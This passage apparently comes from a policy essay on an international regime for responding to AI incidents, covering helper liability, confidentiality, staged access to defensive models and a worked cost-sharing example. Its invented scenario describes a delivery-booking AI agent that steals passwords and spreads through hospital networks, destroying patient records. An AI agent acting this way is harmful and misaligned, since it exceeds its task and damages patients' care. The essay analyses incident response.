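A foreign engineer who enters a hospital's network may be breaking the law, and may be sued for shutting down the wrong server. The regime could adopt the immunity and claims rules of the nuclear Assistance Convention, but it would have to extend them beyond the requesting state's territory, because an engineer working remotely could disable a system in a country that never asked for help. Many governments opted out of the nuclear rules, and governments could also opt out of similar rules in an AI treaty.

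Helpers may also see patient records, unrepaired security flaws or a developer's unreleased model. A promise of confidentiality offers little protection if the helper works for a rival company or an intelligence service. The regime could record every file that helpers open, let the requesting state reject individual helpers, and temporarily bar helpers from working on competing products. Each of these rules would make it harder to find enough people. A suspicious government might also use its power to reject helpers to keep out anyone who could discover its negligence, as North Korea once refused aid workers who spoke Korean.

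Staged release works better for some AI tools than for food. The World Food Programme could not recover grain after a mill had ground it. A defensive model that stays on its supplier's servers is easier to control, because the supplier can restrict it to certain networks, check for misuse and end access after a month. Money could arrive in instalments, as it does from the IMF, with each payment depending on repairs.

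However, the supplier of such a model would see every weakness the model found in the recipient's networks. A neutral organisation could host the model instead, if the developer trusted that organisation with one of the developer's most valuable secrets. Even after access ended, the recipient would still know about any flaws the model had found in software that other countries use.

### An invented incident

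Suppose a foreign company builds an AI agent to book deliveries. The agent steals passwords and spreads through the hospital networks of a country that has prequalified for help. The government reports that 60 hospitals have lost their patient records and asks for a containment team, a defensive model and money for temporary systems.

Nobody yet knows who owns the agent, but a neighbouring country has confirmed similar damage, which is enough to escalate under the sixth criterion. A containment team begins work remotely within hours and sends a description of the agent's activity to several developers. One of them recognises its product, reports this the same day and shuts the agent down.

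Outside specialists then find that the agent damaged records at 40 hospitals. The other 20 had switched off their systems as a precaution and could restart them the next day, so the government's figure was too high but not dishonest. Temporary systems cost $500,000 per hospital, or $20 million for the 40. The fund pays half of this for a prequalified country, so it releases $10 million in stages instead of the $15 million it would have paid on the government's first figure. The hospitals can also use the defensive model for 30 days, running on its supplier's servers.

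The fund spends another $4 million on containment, including the model, and $1 million on the specialists. A panel later assigns 80% of the $25 million total cost to the developer and 20% to the government, because the hospitals had ignored a warning to change their passwords. The developer's $20 million share is reduced to $15 million because it reported promptly. It pays $10 million to the fund and $5 million to the government.

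| Amounts in millions of dollars | Pays at first | Bears if the developer pays its bill | Bears if nobody pays the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Requesting state | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Developer | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If the developer whose agent caused the damage goes bankrupt, it pays nothing toward the repairs, and its home government's guarantee should cover the $15 million. If that government breaks its promise, the requesting state bears 40% of the cost, twice the share the panel assigned to it.
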